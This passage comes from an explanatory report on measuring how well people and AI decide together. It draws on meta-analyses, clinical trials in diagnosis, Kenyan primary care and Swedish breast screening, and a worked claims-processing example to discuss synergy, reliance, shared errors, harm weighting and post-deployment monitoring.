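One proposed design, the "stepped double wedge", is meant to measure all four. Some people always have the advice, some never do, some start at different times and some stop at different times. A trial with five periods needs ten schedules, which leaves fewer people for the main comparison. With only a few dozen caseworkers, the city would do better to assign each person to one condition throughout and compare early results with late ones. It would then learn whether the benefit was growing or fading, but not how much of the change came from exposure to the software.

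A city that already uses the software sees only the joint decisions, not what the person or the AI would have decided alone. Khosravi and Huo's method, TEAM-DESIGN, chooses which past cases to repeat with the person alone or the AI alone. It repeats more cases where the missing result is hard to predict and fewer where repeating them is expensive. It also repeats more cases for whichever comparison is harder to settle, the combination against the person or the combination against the AI. In simulations where one comparison was clearly harder, it correctly found 77% of the time that the combination beat both alternatives, compared with 65% for a standard method with the same budget. When the comparisons were equally hard, it did worse than the standard method (39% against 44%).

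### Settling the analysis in advance

The earlier table of reliance rates lists eight measures for each of the city's two interfaces. If the software had no effect on any of the eight and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would still be 34%. The measures overlap, so the actual chance would be lower, but an evaluator who picks the best measure afterwards can easily find a success. Collins (2025), in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, recalls the small samples and flexible analyses that made much of experimental psychology unreliable before the mid-2010s.

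The remedy is to publish a plan that names one main outcome, the smallest difference that matters, and the rules for excluding people. For the city, the main outcome could be final accuracy, with harmful switches as a secondary measure. If the combination must beat both the person alone and the AI alone, the test needs no correction for making two comparisons, as Khosravi and Huo point out, because a lucky result in one is not enough to pass.

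*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) suggests secondary measures for how people used the AI, what went wrong and what changed over time. One of its outcome measures compares the accuracy of the final decisions with the 95% that the city would reach if a user always knew who was right in a disagreement. Interface A falls ten points short of that score and interface B nine. Lee treats the 95% as a reference point and not a target.

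The 86% figure from Bogani and colleagues' sparrow experiment excludes people who never used the correction feature. The city should instead count all caseworkers in the arm to which it assigned them, including those who ignore the software, because some staff will also ignore it in everyday use.

### Reporting early trials with DECIDE-AI

A laboratory test does not establish that a system is safe in live use. In medicine, researchers usually run a small live study before a large trial. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) lists what researchers should report from the small study. The guideline, known as DECIDE-AI, came from a consensus process with 151 experts from 18 countries and has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones.

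Several of the reporting items from Vasey and colleagues cover matters that studies of software accuracy leave out. Researchers should describe how they recruited and trained users, how often users agreed with the AI, and when users changed their minds because of it. They should also report errors, risks to patients, changes to the system during the study, and how users' performance developed with experience. Vasey and colleagues treat clinicians as participants along with patients, because a system's effect depends on who uses it.

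DECIDE-AI does not require a comparison group. Its developers reasoned that early studies are usually too small to establish a benefit and have other purposes, such as finding safety problems. That is reasonable for a first live study, but it means a hospital can complete the checklist without learning whether its doctors decide better with the AI. Vasey and colleagues also say that following the guideline does not show that a study is well designed, since it covers only reporting. The randomised trials that should come later have separate guidelines, SPIRIT-AI for their plans and CONSORT-AI for their reports.

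The experts debated whether to include users' trust in the AI. They agreed that trust affects how much a system influences decisions, and that knowing how trust develops would help researchers decide when to start collecting data in a larger trial. They left it out because there is no commonly accepted way to measure trust in clinical AI.

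## What tests of joint performance have found

People usually decide better with AI than without it, but a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall is largest when the AI outperforms the person. Exceptions occur mostly where people can question the AI or divide the work with it.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

The largest review is *AutoAnalysis*, the meta-analysis of generative AI introduced in the previous section. Its 1,955 comparisons come from 420 papers, which measure success in accuracy, marks, minutes and other units. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore converted every result into Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores (with a small correction for small samples):

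g = (average with AI − average of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

If the accuracy of the city's caseworkers has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the rise from 80% to 85% with interface A is a g of 0.5. If the caseworkers were more alike, with a standard deviation of five points, the same rise would be a g of 1.0. Researchers can use g to compare different experiments on one scale, but a buyer can't tell from g alone how many more decisions will be right.

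In the version of 26 October 2026, augmentation averaged 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outscores about 70% of people without it. Synergy averaged −0.35 across the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone. With the caseworkers' ten-point spread, that would be like caseworkers scoring 81.5% with software that is right 85% of the time alone.

An earlier review by the same three researchers, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found this pattern in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used non-generative AI. The two reviews share almost no studies, so their agreement does not come from counting the same experiments twice.

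| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Comparisons behind the synergy figure | 370 | 171 |

Results vary too much between experiments for either average to predict how a particular system will perform. For both outcomes, the 2026 review estimated that about 93% of the variation came from real differences between experiments rather than chance (a statistic called I²). The synergy figure is also sensitive to a few experiments. Removing eight outliers from the 54 experiments that tested the AI alone shrinks the loss from −0.35 to −0.20, though it remains significant. Comparing each result with the better of two noisy scores probably also exaggerates the loss a little, for the reason given in the previous section.

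The estimate of augmentation may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A standard method for estimating the number of missing studies gave an estimate of zero, but Vaccaro and colleagues accept that some may still be missing.

The review also looked for moderators, features of an experiment that are associated with larger or smaller effects. Augmentation was greater when the AI explained its answers, and smaller among people recruited from online marketplaces for small tasks. Both augmentation and synergy were higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately, without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that share one feature often share others. The synergy result for divided work (p = 0.031) therefore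 justifies a direct test but does not establish that dividing the work improves synergy.

### How far to trust an automated review

AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 review. They found 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts, and included 420 papers after reading the full texts. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from another company redo the work on random samples of 30. The model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full texts, and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size in the extracted data.

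That last result offers limited reassurance. Even if one paper in ten contained an error, a sample of 30 would have about a 4% chance of containing none. A second model is also more likely to share a misreading of a paper's design than a miscopied number. A few such mistakes would hardly change the augmentation average, which is drawn from 451 experiments, but they could matter more for the synergy average, which is drawn from only 54.

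The review leaves out preprints and papers in other languages, and it combines gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality that are not equally useful to someone buying decision support.

### Why synergy is harder with a stronger AI

In the 2024 review, synergy averaged +0.46 when people alone outperformed the AI and −0.54 when the AI alone outperformed people. When the AI was better, augmentation was 0.74, so people with the AI's help did much better than people working alone but still fell well short of the AI alone.

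In one experiment, people were more accurate with an AI's help on two tasks, but they outperformed the AI alone on only one. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, nine points above their own accuracy and 17 above the AI's.

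When there are only two possible answers, a person improves on the AI only if more than half of their overrides are right, which largely explains these results. Users of interface B are right in 70 of their 130 overrides, a net gain of ten correct answers, while users of interface A are right in 30 of 60 and gain nothing. In the hotel-review task, wrong overrides must have outnumbered right ones by about four in every 100 reviews.

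As an AI becomes more accurate, people find it harder to be right in half of their overrides. If the city's software improved to 95% accuracy while the caseworkers stayed at 80%, and their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on 230 of 1,000 claims. The software would be right on 190 of those. To improve on the software alone, caseworkers would have to pick out the other 40 without overriding it on too many of the 190.

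A person who is more accurate than the AI has an easier task. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the cases in the 2024 review, so they could always keep their own answer. Ignoring all advice would give them the better of the two scores only if they were more accurate than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a further reason, that people who are more accurate overall are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. People in the bird task must have done something like this, because they would have scored 81% if they had ignored the AI.

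*Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study in which an AI model outperformed 78% of 227 radiologists at reading chest X-rays. Showing radiologists the model's output did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight.

People can also fail in the opposite way, by no longer correcting the AI at all. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls this the "dominance trap" and reports finding it in an analysis of seven clinical case studies. A person who accepts every answer performs as well as the AI alone but no better, which rules out synergy. The paper also found that synergy is still possible with some automation bias if the person and the AI tend to make different errors.

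### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that following whichever of the person and the AI is more confident is not safe in every situation, and that the same is true of almost every other rule for combining their judgments.

Peng and colleagues consider parties who each estimate the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. The estimates are calibrated, so the answer is yes in 20% of the cases to which a party gives a probability of 20%. A fixed rule then turns the estimates into a decision. Peng and colleagues call a rule *reliable* if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party, whatever the cases are like. They call a rule *non-collaborative* if it always follows the same party, except possibly when another party is completely certain. There is also a minor exception for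 estimates of exactly 50%. They prove that every reliable rule is non-collaborative.

Reliability requires only that the combination perform at least as well as its weaker member. A sensible rule can still fail to meet this standard, as a hypothetical set of 200 scans shows.

| Scans | Doctor's estimate of disease | AI's estimate of disease | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
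| 30 | 20% | 60% | 30 |
| 30 | 60% | 20% | 30 |
| 20 | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. Each gives a 20% chance of disease to 150 patients, of whom 30 are ill, and a 60% chance to 50 patients, of whom 30 are ill. If each diagnoses disease whenever the estimate is above 50%, each is right on 150 of the 200 scans, or 75%.

If the hospital follows the more confident party, an estimate of 20% overrides an estimate of 60%, because it implies an 80% chance that the patient is healthy. The hospital therefore declares all 60 disputed patients healthy, although all of them are ill, and is right on only 120 scans, or 60%. Averaging the two estimates gives 40% for each disputed patient and leads to the same mistakes.

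Diagnosing disease whenever the two disagree would get 180 of these scans right. But the estimates give the hospital no reason to adopt that rule, and if all the disputed patients had been healthy, it could have got fewer scans right than either party alone.

The example is contrived, because when a doctor and an AI both suspect disease in a group of patients, at least some of them usually have it. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not imply that combinations usually fail. It also applies only to rules based solely on the estimates, whereas a doctor can look at the scan again.

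According to Peng and colleagues, the one safe way to collaborate is for one party to make the decisions and the other to step in only when it is certain, to correct obvious mistakes. An estimated 95% chance of being right is not enough, because that estimate may be much too high for the cases in which the other party disagrees. Any other successful combination needs either independent errors or data on which party tends to be right when they disagree. The city's split between typical and atypical claims provides such data, which lets Guo and colleagues' perfect user reach 89%.

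### Learning from feedback

People can learn who tends to be right only if they find out how cases turned out, and participants in most experiments never do. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. Only ten had any condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

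Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. Synergy averaged −0.31 with explanations but no feedback and +0.30 with both, though the second figure rests on 24 comparisons and has a 95% credible interval from −0.18 to 0.48. Perhaps explanations are useful mainly to people who can check whether similar ones were right before. That could be part of the reason the 2024 review found no overall benefit from explanations.

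No experiment in the set assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the results. Feedback is not always enough, since the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments saw every outcome and still relied on worthless labels. Many workplaces also offer little feedback, and a caseworker who pays a false claim may never learn that it was false.

### Gains from conversation

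The most striking evidence of synergy comes from an experiment in which people could talk to the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered alone and then with one of two language models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

Alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by 16. Riedl and Weidmann call both gains synergy, but they compare people with AI to people alone, which is augmentation. In the stricter sense, synergy is the gain over whichever of the two does better alone. That gain is closer to eight points with GPT-4o, which was more accurate than people, and remains 16 with Llama, which was less accurate.

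People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which people saw an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. In those experiments, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong. The reanalysis also casts doubt on the earlier finding that people and AI together did better than either alone on law school questions. The finding held for the questions used, but not when the analysis treated them as a sample from a larger set.

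Conversation is a plausible reason for the difference. A person can ask a chatbot to explain one step, notice that the step is wrong, and still use the rest of the answer. But the two sets of experiments also used different questions, models and participants. To isolate the effect of conversation, an experiment would have to randomly assign people either to converse with an AI or to receive its finished answers to the same questions.

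The results also depend on the models tested. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. People can contribute much more when an AI misses 29% of the questions than when it misses 3%.

Skill at working with AI was partly separate from skill at answering the questions. The correlation between people's performance alone and with AI was only 0.34, and people whose messages took account of what information the AI had tended to do better with it. An evaluator who recruits the best caseworkers may therefore not be recruiting the best users of the city's software.

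### Physicians and language models

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a better way of working with AI would help physicians. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case, compare its diagnoses with the physician's, and comment on where they agreed and disagreed. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's opinion first, and the other gave its own answers before seeing the AI's.

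| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both ways of using the AI produced clear augmentation but no synergy. The AI alone had the highest average, but its lead over the assisted physicians was not significant. The 2025 preprint *From Tool to Teammate* explains that the 30 AI responses scored were too few to settle a difference of a few points. The 75% may also be too low, because it comes from the first answers of physicians who knew a second opinion was coming, not from a separate group.

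Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps than the other group, though the two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly. A survey would not have revealed this difference, because 96% of one group and 95% of the other said they would use the tool in their daily work.

The second opinion was also less independent than it looked. When the AI had seen the physician's three diagnoses, its own list included all three in 48% of the cases sampled, even though the researchers had told it to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers. When it had not seen them, its list included all three diagnoses from other physicians on the same case only 3% of the time. An AI that repeats a physician's diagnoses is less likely to catch a wrong one.

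An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues used the same cases and scoring with ordinary GPT-4 and found no significant improvement. Everett and colleagues credit their redesigned workflow for the better result. This is reasonable because the physicians' unaided scores and the AI's own scores were similar in the two trials. However, their participants also watched a live demonstration of the tool. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises a third trial, in which GPT-4 helped physicians decide how to treat patients, but the physicians using it took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

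The gap can be much larger on open-ended work. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 250 Chinese physicians to write treatment strategies for difficult cases. Specialists had listed what a good strategy for each case should cover. On a scale from 0 to 100, physicians averaged 53.4 unaided and 66.3 with the AI. The AI's own strategies scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians it assisted.

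This study also tested physicians who could consult only reference material from the AI's knowledge base. They averaged 61.1, so more than half of the 13-point gain was available without the AI's strategies. For a hospital choosing between the AI and a good reference tool, the relevant gain is the remaining five points or so. The scores measure how fully a strategy met the specialists' requirements, and nobody treated patients according to these strategies.

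### How far AI alone can lead

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A panel of 21 generalist physicians got 19.9% right. But the physicians had to work without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

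Physicians in ordinary practice can look things up and ask colleagues, so the gap of about 65 points probably overstates the system's advantage over them. The study compared the AI with physicians who did not use it, so it measured neither augmentation nor synergy.

The result indicates that physicians in a joint test would probably improve greatly by accepting most of the system's diagnoses but still do worse than the system alone, even if its true lead were half as large. To beat it, they would need to recognise its errors in cases that most of them could not diagnose themselves. They may have more opportunity to do this with real patients, because they can examine them and notice things missing from a written case. Whether a physician should still make the final decision is a separate question.

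### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Written cases have known answers, but they can't show whether patients get better, which is what matters to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested AI Consult, a language model that checks clinicians' notes as they write them and warns of possible mistakes, in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without it. In this design, called a cluster-randomised trial, all of a clinician's patients are in the same group.

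Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result favoured the AI, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result probably reversed because the groups were spread unevenly. One clinic, for example, contributed 585 patients without AI and 90 with it. Neither result is statistically significant. The researchers estimate an effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, which rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

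Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71) appropriate in the AI group. An earlier, non-randomised study of nearly 40,000 visits in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), had found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with a similar tool. Some of its authors worked for OpenAI.

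Two things could explain why the notes were better but patient outcomes were similar. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure with or without AI, so better decisions could have raised that figure by only about two percentage points. Alternatively, because the experts judged the visits from the notes, AI Consult may have improved what clinicians wrote more than what they did.

Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92%. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20%, and the experts judged 72% of their responses to the advice clinically unjustified. Under-reliance may have limited the benefit, though the trial cannot show how patients would have fared if clinicians had followed more of the advice.

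### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial of breast screening, with nearly 106,000 women, has the most favourable results of any large trial discussed here. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is the usual practice. In the other group, an AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates come from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

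| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These include cancers that the radiologists missed. The trial tested whether the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI group narrowly met this limit. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, since a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

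The rise in sensitivity was significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Finding additional cancers is a benefit only if those cancers would have caused harm. The position paper argues that most would have, because they were mainly small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. A clear fall in interval cancers would be stronger evidence of benefit.

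MASAI compared two ways of running a screening programme and had no group in which the AI read mammograms alone, so it cannot show synergy. It also cannot separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from the effect of marking suspicious areas, because the AI group had both. But the radiologists had 44% less reading to do, so a screening service short of radiologists could benefit even if the AI did not make their decisions more accurate.

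## Measuring harm before and after deployment

A screening programme that missed half as many cancers but recalled more healthy women would probably do less harm, even if its overall accuracy fell. Overall accuracy gives every error the same weight, whatever its consequences. To measure safety, an evaluator has to count each kind of error separately, weight it by its consequences, and keep counting after deployment, because people's behaviour may change.

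### Weighting errors by the harm they do

The city's caseworkers can make two kinds of mistake. A miss is paying a claim they should have investigated, and a false alarm is investigating a claim they should have paid. Suppose the city decides that a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, and gives misses a weight of 10 and false alarms a weight of 1.

| Results for 1,000 claims | Right decisions | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
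|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with interface A | 850 | 20 | 130 | 330 |
| Caseworkers with interface B | 860 | 35 | 105 | 455 |
| Software alone | 850 | 25 | 125 | 375 |
| Caseworkers alone | 800 | 40 | 160 | 560 |

Interface B leads to more correct decisions, but interface A does 27% less harm. Only B achieves synergy when performance is measured by accuracy, and only A does when it is measured by harm, because A's total harm is 45 below that of the software alone while B's is 80 above it. B does more harm because its users keep more of their own answers, and caseworkers miss more cases than the software does.

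B would also have looked better on a count of harmful switches, with 30 against A's 70. But A had only 20 misses, so at least 50 of its harmful switches led to needless investigations, which are the less serious error. The trust survey happened to favour the less harmful interface, but it would have done so whichever kind of error the software made.

The ranking depends on the weights. A does less harm than B if a miss is weighted more than about 1.7 times as heavily as a false alarm. If the city suspends payments during an investigation, a family could lose its home because of a false alarm, and claimants might want to reverse the weights. The weighted harm would then be 1,320 for A and 1,085 for B. False alarms are a problem in medicine too. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, AI that looks for polyps, small growths in the bowel, leads doctors to remove about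 11 to 39% more harmless ones, which adds laboratory work and some risk to the patient. An evaluator should therefore publish the counts of both misses and false alarms, so that people with other priorities can apply their own weights.

The city weights failing to investigate a claim that needs it ten times as heavily as investigating one that doesn't, so a caseworker should investigate whenever the chance that a claim needs it exceeds one in 11. If warnings are right 20% of the time, a caseworker who dismisses them will usually be correct but will still add to the expected harm.

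If two separate groups had each judged 1,000 real claims, the margin of error on the 125-point difference between A and B would be about 150 points, so it would take a larger test to show which has the lower total. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the misses, because they are few and each counts for ten.

### Errors that people and AI share

Caseworkers are wrong on 20% of claims and the software on 15%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 3% of claims. In the example both are wrong on 5%, and the difference is the covariance:

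P(both wrong) = P(person wrong) × P(AI wrong) + covariance

0.05 = 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.02

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) used this formula in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* to study radiologists and a program that marks suspicious features on mammograms. The covariance is positive when the same cases are difficult for both. Suppose caseworkers are never wrong on the easy half of the city's claims, while the software is wrong on 5% of them. On the hard half, caseworkers are wrong on 40% and the software on 25%. Even if their errors are unrelated within each half, both will be wrong on 10% of the hard claims, which is 5% of all claims.

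A negative covariance means the program tends to be right where the radiologist is wrong, and vice versa. Strigini and colleagues point out that a program especially good at finding cancers that radiologists miss could be very useful, even if it did much worse on most other cancers. Such a program would score poorly if tested alone.

To compare overlap between tasks, researchers often convert the covariance to a correlation, φ (phi), which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they coincide completely:

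φ = covariance ÷ √[P(person wrong) × P(person right) × P(AI wrong) × P(AI right)]

The city's φ is 0.14. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found much more overlap on questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The correlation was 0.41 between people and an AI model, and 0.60 between two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. People were therefore a more independent check on a model than a second model was. If the city's φ were 0.41, its caseworkers and software would both be wrong on about 89 claims instead of 50, so even someone who always knew which to believe could get only 91% right.

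The AI's help seems to have increased the overlap between its errors and people's. When Sonnet was wrong, groups of three people were right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% of the time when they saw three possible answers from Sonnet. Overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% without help and 61.7% with it), because people with help did better on the questions that Sonnet got right. They also recognised more of the safe plans but fewer of the unsafe ones (81.2%, compared with 89.7% without help). Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't establish cause and effect.

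It is hard to make a language model err differently from people through prompting alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tried several kinds of prompt, such as one asking the model to predict and correct human mistakes. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task turned a positive correlation between the model's errors and people's errors into a negative one.

People may also give too much weight to an AI's agreement. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person with "correlation neglect", who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation. The city's caseworkers and software were wrong on 6.7% of the claims on which they agreed, compared with the 4.2% expected if their errors were independent. A caseworker with correlation neglect would therefore be too confident in those decisions.

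The covariance formula assumes that the person and the AI judge separately. When the person sees the AI's advice, Strigini and colleagues measure how often the person fails when the AI succeeds and how often the person fails when it fails. In the city example, these rates, traditionally called under-reliance and over-reliance, are 4% and 80% with interface A and 7% and 53% with interface B. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a similar effect. Readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer, and they spent less time looking at the cancer.

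### The proposal to benchmark joint reliability

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that safety tests should measure how reliable a person and an AI are together. Radpour criticizes LabSafety Bench, a test of whether AI can identify laboratory hazards. Its developers judged current models unsafe because none exceeded 70% accuracy. Radpour replies that a model which notices two hazards in three is still valuable as a second check on a tired or distracted scientist. If the scientist notices 80% of hazards, the AI notices 70%, and their misses are independent, both miss 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%, of hazards.

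Radpour is right that the AI's accuracy alone can't determine how safe the laboratory is. But the 6% figure assumes that the scientist's and the AI's errors are independent. With the correlation of 0.41 that Shi and colleagues measured, both would miss the same hazard about 13.5% of the time, and the AI's contribution would shrink from 14 percentage points to 6.5. The calculation also assumes that the scientist acts on every correct warning. Radpour's largest projected gain, 35 points, is for a night-shift worker who notices only half of the hazards, and someone that tired may well ignore the AI's warnings too.

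The arithmetic works even less well for decisions like the city's. It would predict that caseworkers and software together get 97% of claims right, but they get 85% or 86%. A scientist can check both lists of hazards, but a caseworker who disagrees with the software has to choose one answer. False alarms can also undermine the second check, because in Parasuraman and Riley's account frequent false alarms led people to disuse automation. Radpour treats them only as "operational friction".

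Radpour acknowledges that errors are most dangerous when people defer to wrong advice and so share the AI's mistakes, and calls for benchmarks that measure the correlation between human and AI errors and whether people act on warnings. Such a benchmark would improve on testing the AI alone. It would have to test people who see the AI's output, because multiplying separate error rates for the person and the AI leaves out both the correlation and the response to warnings.

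### Rare harms, subgroups and recovery

The average harm per case can be low even if the system makes a catastrophic error once in a thousand cases. If a city tested the system on 1,000 claims and saw no catastrophic errors, the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a city that handles 50,000 claims a year would see 150 catastrophic errors annually.

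Evaluators can add dangerous cases to the test, but this may change how people behave. Strigini and colleagues note that cancers made up a much larger share of the mammograms in one trial than in real screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer. Radiologists who expect to find cancer may search harder than they would at work, so the trial could underestimate what they miss.

Averages can also hide harm to particular groups. If 100 of the city's 1,000 claims came from self-employed people, and 40 of interface A's 130 false alarms were among them, the city would needlessly investigate 40% of self-employed claimants but only 10% of everyone else. The type of task can matter just as much. In Shi and colleagues' study, one form of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias but lowered it by 26 on a set of factual questions. *How to discriminate between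 computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalyses the work of 50 professionals who each read 180 mammograms, and warns that common methods of assessment may miss cases in which a computer aid makes decisions worse.

Some wrong recommendations do no lasting harm because someone catches them. Even if the caseworker accepts one, a supervisor or an appeal may correct it, so the evaluator should record how many errors the city reverses and how long this takes. An investigation that ends after two days does much less harm than one that lasts six months. Appeals reveal very few misses, though, because few people appeal a decision to pay them.

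A designer can also set limits on harm in advance. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes a method that lets the user specify how often the AI may undermine a right judgement and how often it may fail to help correct a wrong one. In an online experiment, people recovered the right answer more often when the limit on failing to help was 50% than when it was 70%. The method controls the AI's errors directly, without modelling how much each user trusts it.

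### Four groups of measures

Lee's framework sorts such measures into four groups. An organisation could calculate most of them from records of first judgements, advice and final decisions.

| Group | Question | Example | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | What happened? | Final accuracy | 85% | 86% |
| Reliance | How did people use the AI? | Acceptance of right advice minus acceptance of wrong advice | 16 points | 40 points |
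| Safety signals | What went wrong? | Harmful switches, as a share of all decisions | 7% | 3% |
| Learning | What changed over time? | Change in the reliance measure between sessions | Needs repeated tests | Needs repeated tests |

B scores better on all three measures with results, although A does less harm under the city's weights. Lee's main measure of harm counts each harmful switch once, regardless of its consequences, so an organisation that uses the framework to judge safety has to add its own weights.

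One safety signal that takes risk into account is the number of *near misses*, which are high-risk cases where the AI was wrong but the person still decided correctly. This number needs careful interpretation because it rises both when people catch more errors and when the AI makes more of them. Another useful signal is how often people break a rule that requires them to refer a case to someone senior. The city could calculate this without knowing the right answer to any claim.

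Lee also suggests a response to each bad result. If people often accept wrong advice, for example, the organisation might train them on cases where the AI fails, or require a second check on risky cases. But the framework doesn't specify how bad a result has to be before anyone acts.

### Monitoring a system in use

The easiest evidence to collect is the override log, which records when people reject the AI's advice. The city's log would contain 60 overrides per 1,000 claims with interface A and 130 with B. It wouldn't show that only half of the overrides with A were right, or that caseworkers had accepted 120 wrong recommendations. Recording the time spent on each claim helps a little. If caseworkers used to take three minutes to agree with the software and now take 20 seconds, they have probably stopped checking, even if the override rate is unchanged.

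Lee suggests using disagreements between caseworkers and the software as a substitute measure when correct answers arrive late. This could badly mislead the city, because caseworkers disagree with the software less often as they defer to it more. The 50 errors that caseworkers and the software share would never show up as disagreements.

To find those errors, the city has to audit a random sample of decisions, including ones where everyone agreed, and establish the right answers as it did for the original test. This is expensive because a small sample may not distinguish the interfaces. In a sample of 200 decisions, auditors should expect about four misses with interface A and seven with B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They could examine more of the claims they consider risky and adjust the totals afterwards, but they would learn little about dangers nobody had thought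 of.

Inserting test cases produces results sooner. The city could add old claims with known answers to the queue, some with deliberately wrong recommendations, and stop the resulting decisions from reaching real claimants. Airport security services similarly add images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags. Test cases can also measure errors of omission if some contain a problem that the software fails to flag. But caseworkers may learn to recognise them, and planted errors may not resemble the software's own. Adding too many would also make errors unrealistically common, the same problem as in a trial with too many cancers.

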